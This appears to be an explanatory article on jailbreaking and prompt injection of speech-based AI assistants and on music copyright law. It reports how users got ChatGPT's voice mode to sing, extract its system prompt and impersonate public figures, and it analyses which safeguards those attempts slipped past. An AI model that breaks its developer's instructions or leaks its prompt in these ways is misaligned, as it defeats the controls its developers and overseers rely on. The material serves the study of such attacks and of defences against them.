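# Prompt injection and jailbreaking of speech-based AI assistants

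## How do speech-based assistants work, and what holds them to their rules?

A speech-based assistant is an AI system that a person talks to and that answers aloud. OpenAI's ChatGPT voice mode and Google's Gemini Live are well-known examples, and businesses use similar assistants on their phone lines to take reservations or answer customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features.

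Developers give speech-based assistants some of the same rules as text chatbots, such as not explaining how to commit a crime. Other rules exist only because the assistant takes in and produces sound. It should not imitate a real person's voice or identify a stranger from the way they speak, and an early release of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was not supposed to sing. Users have talked assistants out of their rules since the assistants appeared. In the best-known case, from September 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode sang a Beatles song despite OpenAI's instructions. How this can happen depends on how the system processes sound between the microphone and the loudspeaker, and on where in that process a developer can intervene.

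### One request through three designs

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks the assistant, half laughing, whose voice is on the radio. The microphone picks up the few words of the question along with the laugh, the pauses, and the broadcast, which includes a voice that isn't the user's.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system of three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed the question, a large language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Transcription removed most of the information in the audio other than the words. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, write that this sequence ignored cues such as tone and pacing, and that running the models in series made replies slow. In the kitchen example, the language model receives only the text of a question about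 a voice on the radio. It can't name the broadcaster unless the transcript also includes part of the broadcast that identifies them.

A cascade passes only text to the language model, which loses the user's tone but makes the system fairly easy to supervise. A developer can check the transcript before the language model starts, and the reply before the synthetic voice reads it out. Both are ordinary text, so filters built for text chatbots work without much change. The transcript filter also checks the same words that the language model receives, so nothing in the user's tone can bypass the filter and influence the model.

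GPT-4o, which OpenAI put behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024, replaced the chain with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, states that one neural network processes all inputs and outputs. The model could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. The wider term "audio-language model" covers any language model that takes sound as input directly, whether or not it also speaks.

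A model that processes audio directly receives laughter, background sound and every speaker's voice, and it may well be able to identify who is speaking. OpenAI treated that ability as a privacy risk and trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice. The model can still name a speaker whom the content of the audio explicitly identifies, or the source of a famous quotation. On OpenAI's own test, correct refusals rose from 83 percent in an early version to 98 percent in the released one. During testing, OpenAI also saw rare instances in which GPT-4o unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A cascade with a fixed synthetic voice has no obvious way of doing this.

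Conversation with GPT-4o still went in turns. A small separate model, the turn detector, used silence to estimate when the user had finished, and then the large model began its response. OpenAI acknowledges that a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn, causing the assistant to interrupt. Turns make requests easier for developers to check because each one is a finished utterance. But there is no longer any text between question and answer, so the developer has to produce a separate transcript, which only partially records what the model received. A filter that reads the transcript can therefore miss differences between requests that are present in the model's input. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, cites earlier findings that forbidden requests converted from text to speech succeed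 particularly often where a system has no explicit transcription stage to inspect.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default with GPT-Live, a full-duplex speech-to-speech model, which means it listens and speaks at the same time. Paying users got GPT-Live-1 and free users the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. The model itself selects many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, and there is no turn detector in its audio path. It can wait when the user trails off, and it can say "mhmm" while they talk. OpenAI says it is also better than its predecessor at focusing on the user's voice when other people are talking nearby.

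The second change in GPT-Live is delegation. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes it to another model, at launch GPT-5.5, and keeps talking until the result comes back. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes two models that share the conversation's context but run separately. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes the background model as a text model in assistants that developers build on GPT-Live-1. If so, the laugh and the radio probably don't reach the background model, and a delegated question again goes through something like the old cascade.

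Delegation also changes what a user could extract from the assistant. The Batch, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting answered 75.2 percent of questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 0.7 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither voice model working alone could plausibly count as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For delegated work, OpenAI relies mainly on the stronger model's safeguards.

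Checking a conversation without turns is harder. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate user and assistant messages, so a server has to construct these from overlapping speech. It uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and assigned speaker can change as more sound arrives. The server makes the message final once one speaker has held the floor long enough. The system thus keeps both a fast draft of the conversation and a slower authoritative record, and Uberti and Malkani do not specify which one the safety checks use. A check on the draft may act on words that the user did not say, while a check on the final record may come after the assistant has spoken its answer.

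### Which designs are in use

All three designs were still in use in 2026. ChatGPT uses the full-duplex design, but at the July launch OpenAI kept the older Standard and Advanced voice modes for people who wanted video or screen sharing. By October 2026, OpenAI had replaced both GPT-Live models with GPT-Live-1.1 and a lighter version called Quip, according to the Russian-language news report *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* on kv.by. Willison (2026) notes in his blog post *Introducing GPT‑Live* that ChatGPT's previous voice mode, which was turn-based, ran on a model from the GPT-4o era whose knowledge stopped some time in 2024. Research on GPT-4o's voice therefore covers roughly the assistant that ChatGPT users talked to until the summer of 2026.

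Voice assistants outside ChatGPT vary more in design. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to other developers on 10 September 2026, it described the traditional voice agent as a chain, or cascade, of transcriber, language model and synthetic voice. One customer quoted in the announcement had just replaced such a cascade and deleted 23,000 lines of code. Cascades are probably still common in commercial phone systems, but OpenAI, which sells the alternative, gives no count.

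The Batch's article briefly describes other companies' systems. Google's Gemini Live provides continuous conversation along with camera and screen sharing, but the article doesn't explain its underlying design. Kyutai, a French laboratory, presented the full-duplex model Moshi in 2024, and Nvidia built its openly downloadable PersonaPlex on Moshi in January 2026. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni joins a text-generating "thinker" to a speech-generating "talker" and trains them as one system. Thinking Machines Lab, like OpenAI, pairs a conversational model with a reasoning model in the background.

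### Four layers of restriction

Developers can use four kinds of measures to hold an assistant to its rules, whatever its design. Training and the system prompt influence what the model produces. Transcript checks and output classifiers run outside the model and can block an answer it would otherwise give.

**Training to refuse** comes after the model has learned from its main body of data. The developer trains it further on examples of wanted behaviour, including refusals, which gives it a strong tendency to refuse similar requests. This can fail when a request looks unlike the examples. Much of the training for speech carries over from text. When OpenAI converted its text safety tests into spoken ones, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 93 percent of cases, against 95 percent in writing. The spoken tests used synthetic voices, which OpenAI acknowledged may not capture varied intonation, background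 noise or people talking over one another. It also reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour weakened with poor audio, noise, echoes and interruptions.

For GPT-Live, OpenAI therefore added tests made from real recordings of users who had agreed to share them. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on requests about illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode. On emotional reliance it scored lower than the older model, 0.82 against 0.88, a difference that OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. These comparisons call for some caution because OpenAI built the test around cases that the older model was handling badly, so a new model that was no better overall would still tend to score higher. kv.by reports that GPT-Live-1.1 did worse than its predecessor in four areas, including mental health and emotional reliance.

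**The system prompt** is the set of instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. It is the easiest layer to change because it requires no retraining. Developers who use GPT-Live-1 can set an assistant's tone, pace and style this way, and OpenAI used a system prompt to tell the first release of Advanced Voice Mode not to sing. The model receives the system prompt as part of its input, together with whatever the user says, and training teaches it to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI calls this ranking the "chain of command" in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company's own top-level rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on a recent revision, thezvi finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Training only inclines the model to follow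 the ranking, and no mechanism prevents the next sound it produces from breaking an instruction.

**Checks on transcripts** run outside the assistant's own model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation classifier over transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. A guard model inspects what goes into the assistant and can block it. Some guard models work on the sound instead of a transcript. Feng and colleagues describe one called VoiceShield, which is built on the speech recogniser Whisper. A user can't persuade a guard model to allow a request, because it takes no part in the conversation, but can still find a request that it fails to recognise. A check limited to text also can't detect a violation that is only in the sound.

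An **output classifier** is a separate model that checks what the assistant produces and can cut it off. Some classifiers check the sound itself. OpenAI gave GPT-4o one that compared the speaking voice with the approved preset voice as the audio was generated, and ended the conversation if they did not match. It also built filters to detect and block music. Each of these checks for only one thing, so the voice classifier would let a harmful sentence through if the approved voice spoke it.

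In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI set out which measures it applied to which risk:

| Risk | Training | System prompt | Transcript check | Sound classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | yes | supplies a sample of the approved voice | none listed | blocks other voices |
| Identifying a person by voice | yes | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| Harmful or illegal content | yes, carried over from text | none listed | user's speech and model's speech | none listed |
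| Erotic or violent speech | none listed | none listed | user's speech | none listed |
| Copyrighted content | yes | no singing at all | text filters adapted to audio | blocks music |

OpenAI relied on training alone to stop the model from answering the question about the radio. If a user found a way of asking it that got past the trained refusal, OpenAI listed no later safeguard that would catch the answer. Copyrighted content is the only risk in the table for which OpenAI used all four layers.

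The distinction between persuading and blocking is a little less clear in GPT-Live. Its checks run during the conversation, and when they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or end the call. Steering, unlike ending the call, leaves the rest of the answer to the model. Running checks alongside the speech suits a product in which users hear any delay as a pause, but the checks can also react after part of an answer has been spoken. When GPT-Live delegates work to another model, the result reflects that model's safety training. In ChatGPT, that is another OpenAI model. Developers who build on GPT-Live-1 may choose GPT-6 Astra or a model from a different company, so the strength of the first layer depends partly on their choice.

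### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its training or instructions forbid. For example, the assistant might refuse to tell the person in the kitchen the broadcaster's name, then reveal it when the person makes naming the broadcaster part of a guessing game.

Prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not authorise. It is direct when the user supplies the instructions, for example by claiming that new rules have replaced the developer's. This form overlaps heavily with jailbreaking. Prompt injection is indirect when the instructions come from someone other than the user, through content the model reads or hears, such as a voice on the kitchen radio giving the assistant an order. Some writers use the term only for the indirect kind. According to thezvi, OpenAI's revised Model Spec similarly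 lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk from harmful instructions by users or developers.

To compare attacks, researchers take a fixed set of forbidden requests, apply the attack to each, and count how many the model answers. The share is the attack success rate. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, slightly simplified:

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, n

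Here n is the number of forbidden requests, x̃ᵢ is the i-th request after the attacker has altered it, and M(x̃ᵢ) is the model's response. E is an evaluator's verdict, which is 1 if the response breaks the safety policy and 0 otherwise. The evaluator is often another language model. The rate therefore depends on the policy and the evaluator as well as the assistant, so two studies that judge answers differently can report different rates for the same behaviour.

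An assistant that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless. Feng and colleagues therefore pair the measure with the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses:

benign refusal rate = (1/m) · Σ R(xⱼ, oⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of harmless requests, xⱼ is the j-th of them, oⱼ is the system's final response to it, and R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues put 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests to ten openly available audio-language models. With no attack and no added defence, the models on average gave unsafe answers to about 7 of the harmful requests and refused about 17 of the harmless ones. Any claim about an attack's effect has to account for those 7, which drew unsafe answers without an attack.

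An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker tries N variations of one request, and the request counts as a success if any of them gets an answer. If each variation had an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 5 percent and N at 20, this is about 64 percent. The real gain is usually smaller because variations of one request tend to succeed or fail together, but a success rate from 20 tries is still not comparable with a rate from one try.

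## How did users get ChatGPT's voice mode to sing?

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode could sing before most paying customers had access to it. *Openai chatgpt advanced voice mode demo accents language*, a copy of an article from The Verge hosted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes early demonstration videos, some of which show the assistant singing in different styles, including a blues version of "Happy Birthday". GPT-4o, the model behind the voice mode, was trained on recorded audio as well as text, so it could generate singing. In August 2024 OpenAI disclosed that it had instructed the model not to sing at all during a limited test release. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) noticed the ban at once and wrote that he was "really sad about this".

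The wider release, to subscribers on the Plus and Team plans, began on 24 September 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rollout in a post, saying it would take the rest of the week (reproduced in the newsletter AI Breakfast, 2024). OpenAI had described the singing ban only as a measure for the earlier test, so it was unclear whether the subscribers' assistant would have the same instruction.

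On 25 September, a user of X who goes by "Pliny the Liberator", known for jailbreaking new models, posted what appeared to be the assistant's system prompt, along with clips of the assistant reciting it. According to King of Computer Media's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode system prompt allegedly leaked* (2024), the prompt forbade singing and humming. It also told the assistant not to imitate a public figure's voice, even on request, and to say it did not know when a user asked who was speaking in a recording. Other lines told it to be a witty companion with a warm, lively and playful manner.

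Pliny warned that the text might be wrong or incomplete, since language models sometimes invent a plausible answer when asked for their instructions. To check, Pliny extracted it again in several new conversations using different techniques, and got the same information. This makes a random invention unlikely, though a model can repeat the same invention across conversations. The line about singing has better support than the rest because it matches what OpenAI had already disclosed about the test release, and because the assistant normally declined when subscribers asked it to sing.

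### "Eleanor Rigby"

Within days of the release, AJ Smith, a software architect who worked on AI at S&P Global, posted a video of himself performing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" with the assistant. "I just said we'd play a game," Smith told Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, as quoted in Futurism (2024). He would play four chords that many pop songs share, and the assistant would call out songs he could sing over them. After a few songs, the assistant began to sing along.

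According to Ars Technica, the assistant sang one line close to the real melody and seemed to be guessing at the tune for the rest. Either the model knew some of the melody or it came close by luck, and it produced the words more reliably than the notes. The video is better evidence that the assistant broke an instruction than that it can reproduce recordings.

"Duet" also overstates what a turn-based assistant could do. Advanced Voice Mode spoke only after its turn detector registered a silence, and a person singing with a guitar pauses often. Some of the assistant's entries may have occurred mid-song because the software treated a gap between two lines as the end of Smith's turn. Nobody has published the timing data that would confirm this.

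### "Happy Birthday" and an explicit rap

Ars Technica also got the assistant to sing "Happy Birthday." Because this involved different people and a different song, it is hard to dismiss Smith's video as a fault in one user's session.

On 27 September, Pliny posted a video of the assistant rapping "WAP", the sexually explicit 2020 song by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion. Pliny said the assistant had sung, sworn, moaned, made sound effects, impersonated a public figure, repeated copyrighted lyrics, and changed its voice to sound like a person of another race. Futurism described the voice as a crude imitation of a Black accent. It also reported that Pliny had wrongly credited the song to Nicki Minaj, but the post describes a performance in her style, so Pliny may have been naming the artist being impersonated.

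If Pliny's list is accurate, the assistant broke at least two instructions in the leaked prompt, one on singing and one on public figures. Pliny's method is unknown. Futurism guessed that it was clever prompting, and had asked for the method by the time it published.

OpenAI's description of its safeguards suggests how such a performance could get past them. If Pliny asked for the song without using explicit language, the check for erotic speech would not have blocked it, because that check covered only the user's words. Another check also covered the assistant's words, but it blocked only high-severity categories, which may not have included crude lyrics.

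It is harder to explain why the classifier that compared the assistant's voice with the approved preset didn't intervene, because OpenAI reported that it caught 100 percent of meaningful deviations in internal tests. Those tests used other preset voices, voices the model had copied from a user's recording, and a range of human samples. Pliny was using the Maple preset. An approved voice putting on an accent differs from all of these, and the classifier may have still recognized it as Maple.

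### Why the ban failed

Most explanations of the singing start with the game Smith says he proposed, which was about naming songs. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, but naming a song is harmless. If Smith never asked for a performance, the model had no such request to refuse.

That explains the failure of only one layer. The system prompt's instruction not to sing applied no matter who proposed singing, so it covered Smith's game as well as direct requests. The absence of a request also can't explain "Happy Birthday", because the journalists were trying to get the assistant to sing.

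Another explanation is that the model generates sound that is likely to follow from everything in the conversation so far, and the instruction not to sing was only one part of that. By the time the assistant joined in, the conversation contained guitar chords, a man singing, and several songs that the assistant had named. GPT-4o received all of this as sound, not as a transcript. In recordings of people making music together, more singing usually follows such a passage.

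The leaked prompt may also have made the model more likely to sing. It told the model to be a lively, playful companion and not to sing. These instructions do not conflict in most conversations, but they do in a music game, where a lively companion would join in. The model then has to prioritize one of its developer's instructions over the other, and as far as the leak shows, the prompt did not specify which.

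The change may also have been too gradual for any single turn to look like a violation. Calling out a title is permitted, shouting a song's words in time with a guitar is closer to a violation, and adding pitch to the shouted words makes it singing. However, the evidence for the middle step is weak. Futurism writes that the assistant was shouting along the words before it began to sing, but in the quotation it prints, Smith mentions only that the assistant shouted out songs. If the assistant went directly from naming titles to singing, the last step was large and this explanation is much weaker.

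Another possibility is that the instruction lost influence as the conversation grew. A system prompt comes at the beginning, and each new turn puts more material between it and the model's next reply. A few songs would probably not have pushed the instruction out of the model's input, so the model would have had to give it less weight. The effect of this distance is hard to separate from the effect of making requests in small steps, because both increase with every turn. When OpenAI tested GPT-Live in 2026 on recordings of real users, it noted that the recordings often included longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model, but it did not measure the two effects separately.

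Finally, the singing could have been due to chance. Models choose their output partly at random, so an assistant that nearly always follows a rule will still break it sometimes. If it sang in one of every 1,000 conversations about music, there would be about 50 cases of singing among 50,000 such conversations. People would post some of those on X and ignore the 49,950 conversations without singing, so the game could seem to work even if it had no effect.

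These explanations cover why the model generated a song, but not why OpenAI's music filters did not block it. In "Eleanor Rigby" the guitar was in Smith's room, so the assistant produced only a single unsteady voice. A filter designed mainly to catch recorded or accompanied music could well miss that, and could miss rap, which has little melody. The filter may also not have been running in the same form when the voice mode reached subscribers. OpenAI published accuracy figures for its voice classifier but not for the music filter.

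OpenAI's testing before the release may not have exposed the gap. In most of its automated tests, OpenAI scored only the text of the model's answers, which is the same whether a line is sung or spoken. Outside testers would have heard the difference. In the last phase, 65 of them held live, multi-turn conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app, and copyright was among the topics that outside testers covered. OpenAI does not report how many testers tried to get the model to sing, or how many succeeded.

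### What can the videos settle?

The evidence supports fairly firmly that the instruction not to sing did not reliably prevent singing, and that the music filter, if it was running, did not reliably stop the result from reaching users. The "Happy Birthday" case also shows that the assistant could sing in a conversation that included a request for a song. Which explanations are correct remains almost entirely open, and several could be true together.

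Each case is a single success. Even if the one attempt in Smith's video were a fair sample of attempts with his game, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the game's success rate would run from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. It is not a fair sample, because people rarely post videos of an assistant declining to sing. None of the three cases includes a count of failed attempts or a comparison with direct requests made under the same conditions. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model or confirm which instructions and filters were active that week.

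Separating the explanations would take repeated conversations that differ in one respect at a time:

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a song | The same game with and without an explicit request to sing |
| The music made singing likely | The same game with spoken titles and no guitar or singing |
| Each step was small | Reaching the last step by stages, or starting with it |
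| The instruction was far back | The same game at the start of a conversation, or after a long unrelated talk |
| Chance | Many repetitions of one conversation, with every failure counted |

Each comparison needs a listener or a sound classifier to judge the outcome, because the transcript that ChatGPT saves doesn't show whether the assistant sang or recited the words. OpenAI also notes in its help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, that transcripts are not verbatim.

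### After 2024

Later singing cases are much harder to document than the three from September 2024. The closest well-reported incident involved an advertisement. Around June 2025, The Decoder, a German technology site, described a user's report that ChatGPT had suddenly played one during a voice conversation, although OpenAI was not serving advertisements. The user had apparently done nothing to prompt it. If the report is right, the model could produce unrequested audio without a game or a gradual build-up. That makes it slightly more plausible that chance, or a learned association between sounds, also contributed to the singing. However, this is one user's account, and a spoken advertisement would not have tested the singing ban.

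GPT-Live listens while it speaks, so it could sing along with a user without waiting for a pause, or stay silent until the user had finished the song. A result from Smith's game on the old assistant therefore may not hold for GPT-Live.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI bans GPT-Live from singing. OpenAI's list of subjects tested before the launch includes impersonation, speaker identification and audio-specific manipulation, but not singing or music. The help page describes how users can change the assistant's tone, pace and style, and has no rule about singing. A video of GPT-Live singing would therefore show a jailbreak only if the user could also show that an instruction against singing was still in force.

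## Why are voice assistants restricted from singing and from reciting copyrighted work?

In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI presented its ban on singing as a copyright measure. Willison understood it as a way to stop the model from reproducing copyrighted audio from its training data.

OpenAI combined the instruction not to sing with three other measures: trained refusals, text filters adapted to speech, and filters that block music. Each measure misses some cases that another can catch. The trained refusal works only if the model recognises a request for copyrighted material. A text filter can match a song's words but not its tune, while a music filter detects the tune but would probably miss spoken lyrics. The instruction not to sing covers every song, but the model did not always follow it.

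OpenAI published no figures on how well any of these measures worked, and no results from its test of how far GPT-4o could repeat content from its training data. It said only that it intended to track the measures' effectiveness and refine them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the singing ban backed up filters that mostly worked or was a stopgap for filters that didn't. OpenAI tied the ban to a limited test, which suggests a stopgap, but the system prompt that leaked in September still contained the ban.

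A developer could also keep songs out of the training data. OpenAI did something similar with images that people had opted out of training. It made digital fingerprints of those images and used them to remove every copy from GPT-4o's data. It describes no similar procedure for songs or lyrics.

### How a model comes to know a song

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. If a passage appears often enough, the predictions can become accurate enough to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on reducing memorisation, summarises earlier findings that larger models memorise more, and that models most readily memorise text they encounter often. Popular lyrics fit that description well because the same words appear on many websites and a chorus repeats within the song.

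*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis of memorisation, cites a test of the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. Researchers generated a billion tokens and looked for passages that matched the training data exactly. The extraction rate was 0.789 percent, which corresponds to 2,934,762 different passages of fifty tokens each. The method counts only exact matches, so it would exclude a verse with one wrong word, even though a listener would still recognise it.

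How often a model reproduces its training text also depends on how it chooses its words. Researchers tested a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on emails from the company Enron. They extracted 1.3 percent of the training text when the model always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, which is closer to how commercial assistants work, the worst-case rate was 9.04 percent. An assistant that garbles a verse once may therefore produce it correctly on another attempt.

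*Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) tested six families of models with prompts from best-selling books and found that the larger models had memorised at least a substantial number of fragments of copyrighted text.

These measurements cover web text, emails and books. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for song lyrics in a current assistant. A single average would be hard to interpret, because the rate could be high for hits and close to zero for songs whose lyrics few people have written down. The lawsuits over lyrics don't provide a representative rate, because the claimants selected the songs.

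Models that generate music can memorise it too. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of systems that turn lyrics into finished songs, describes an experiment by Roh and colleagues on YuE, an openly available lyrics-to-song model. When given the exact lyrics of an existing song, YuE could replicate the song itself. The commercial service Suno screens prompts to prevent this, but Roh and colleagues got past the screening with lyrics that kept the original's sound pattern and changed its meaning.

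If the words of a song can lead a voice assistant to produce its tune, a user who supplies the words is much closer to getting it. A filter that compares words can miss a song whose words have changed but whose tune is intact, which is a good reason to have a separate music filter. It is less clear how much recorded music GPT-4o memorised. It is a conversational model, OpenAI has not disclosed how much music was in its training data, and in the "Eleanor Rigby" video it reproduced the words more reliably than the notes.

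### Three requests and four measures

Suppose the person in the kitchen asks the assistant to perform "Greensleeves", a sixteenth-century English song, and "Eleanor Rigby". The person also asks for "Eleanor Rigby" as it sounds on the Beatles' record, with an imitation of Paul McCartney's voice.

The words and traditional tune of "Greensleeves" are in the public domain, so anyone can sing them. But a modern arrangement or a particular recording may be copyrighted, and a model that had memorised one could reproduce it by accident.

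"Eleanor Rigby" is still under copyright as a composition, which includes both words and melody. Reciting just the words or humming just the tune could infringe that copyright.

Imitating a recorded song also raises questions about the copyright in the recording and the singer's rights over their voice. The recording's copyright is separate from the songwriters' rights and often belongs to a record company. In the United States it covers only the recorded sounds themselves, so a band that re-creates a record from scratch does not infringe it. A very close replica by a model that learned from the record is harder to classify, because it could be either an imitation or a copy. Copyright doesn't cover a singer's voice as such, but some American states let performers sue over imitations. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler's claim against Ford over an advertisement in which another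 singer imitated her.

If OpenAI's four measures worked as it described them, they would treat the requests as follows:

| Measure | "Greensleeves" | "Eleanor Rigby" | Imitation of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | allows it | refuses | refuses |
| Text filter | allows it | can match the words | can match the words, but not the voice |
| Music filter | blocks it | blocks it | blocks it |
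| Instruction not to sing | forbids it | forbids it | forbids it |

As a copyright rule, a ban on singing is both too broad and too narrow. Only the trained refusal and the text filter distinguish copyrighted songs from those that are free to use. The other two measures apply to singing or music regardless of who owns it, and they don't stop the assistant from speaking the copyrighted words of "Eleanor Rigby" in its normal voice.

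### The case for and against a ban on all singing

The ban covers even harmless songs such as "Happy Birthday". The music publisher Warner/Chappell charged for its use for decades, but in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the company did not own a valid copyright in the words, and a settlement the next year left the song free to use in the United States. When journalists at Ars Technica got ChatGPT to sing it in 2024, the assistant broke OpenAI's instruction but probably did not infringe any copyright.

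The main argument for a broad rule is that it is simple. A developer can state it in one sentence, and a tester can check it without knowing who owns the song. A rule that allowed only songs that are out of copyright would require the assistant to identify the song, its writers, the dates that determine when copyright ends, and the country whose law applies. It would have to do this in a conversation, where users notice a one-second delay.

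Birthday songs show how easily that could go wrong. A German user who asks for "the birthday song" could mean "Happy Birthday" or Rolf Zuckowski's "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", which German families also sing. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, Zuckowski's song is one of nine whose lyrics were at issue when OpenAI lost a copyright case in Munich. Mistakes may also be expensive. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026) reports that music publishers are seeking up to $150,000 per work from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, which would come to a maximum of about $75 million for the roughly 500 songs in that case.

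A ban on all singing, if the model follows it, also covers songs that the user never requested. In the same lawsuit, the publishers allege that an investigator asked Claude to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and that Claude returned the words of Don McLean's "American Pie". The request named no existing song, so a model trained to refuse requests for copyrighted lyrics would have had little reason to refuse it.

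A ban on singing deprives ordinary users of lullabies, nursery rhymes for learning a language, help with finding a note, and performances of songs they wrote themselves. Compliance is also harder to check than it seems, because a tester has to decide whether rapping, chanting or humming counts as singing. The leaked prompt mentioned humming separately, which suggests that OpenAI had noticed this problem.

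Some critics doubt that even a rule limited to copyrighted lyrics achieves much. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by thezvi, objects that song lyrics, unlike the text of a paywalled article, are usually free to read online. Robinson (2026) reports the publishers' answer in *Music Publishers Sue Anthropic For Copyright Infringement*: lyrics websites pay for licences. An assistant that supplies the same words without a licence makes those websites unnecessary and costs the publishers the fees. This argument is fairly strong for popular songs under copyright, although it depends on users switching from the websites to the assistant, and it doesn't apply to songs in the public domain, such as "Greensleeves".

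The broad rule is easiest to defend during a short test, while the developer is still learning how well its filters work. Once the filters can tell songs apart, simplicity is a much weaker reason to keep the rule. OpenAI has not published enough about its music filter to show whether it could do this.

### The Munich ruling

The court cases over lyrics concern text chatbots, but they affect voice assistants because the same model can often handle both text and speech. GEMA, the German society that represents songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, Munich's Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

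According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. A model stores parameters, the numbers from which it calculates the probability of each next word, rather than a readable copy of a song. The court said this difference did not matter because the lyrics could be retrieved from the parameters, and it held that memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

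OpenAI relied on exceptions in German and European law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court held that those exceptions permit copying for analysis, and that copies remaining inside a model serve no analytical purpose.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). OpenAI must also pay damages and tell GEMA how much revenue the reproductions generated. GEMA lost only on its claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

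The finding about the model itself matters most for the measures in the GPT-4o system card, because refusals, filters and a singing ban act only on requests or outputs. If a memorised lyric is already an unlawful copy, an assistant that never recites it still infringes. The developer would then need a licence, or a model that does not contain the lyric. *ParaPO* notes that models spread high-risk information across many parameters, so removing one item is difficult. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that compliance might be technically hard but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests combining output rules, filters, licences and retraining.

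The ruling is not final. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case summary lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Both sides had suggested asking the European Court of Justice to interpret the relevant EU law, but the Munich judges declined. A Hungarian case already before the European court, C-250/25, may clarify some of the same questions. Even if the appeal court rejects the idea that a model contains a copy, OpenAI could still be liable for what ChatGPT recites, because the order also covers outputs.

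### The American cases

In the leading American case over lyrics, the music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023. They allege that Claude gave their investigators identical or nearly identical copies of the lyrics to songs such as "Roar" and "I Will Survive" when asked for them. The court has not yet ruled on the main question.

The two sides settled part of the dispute in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to maintain its guardrails against reproducing copyrighted lyrics and to respond promptly in writing when the publishers raised a concern, according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*. The publishers later claimed that by agreeing, Anthropic had conceded the merits of their complaint about outputs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers ‘remain very confident’ of winning Anthropic case*. That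 reading goes rather far, since a company can promise to keep a safeguard without admitting that it broke the law. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued, because money could compensate the publishers for any harm.

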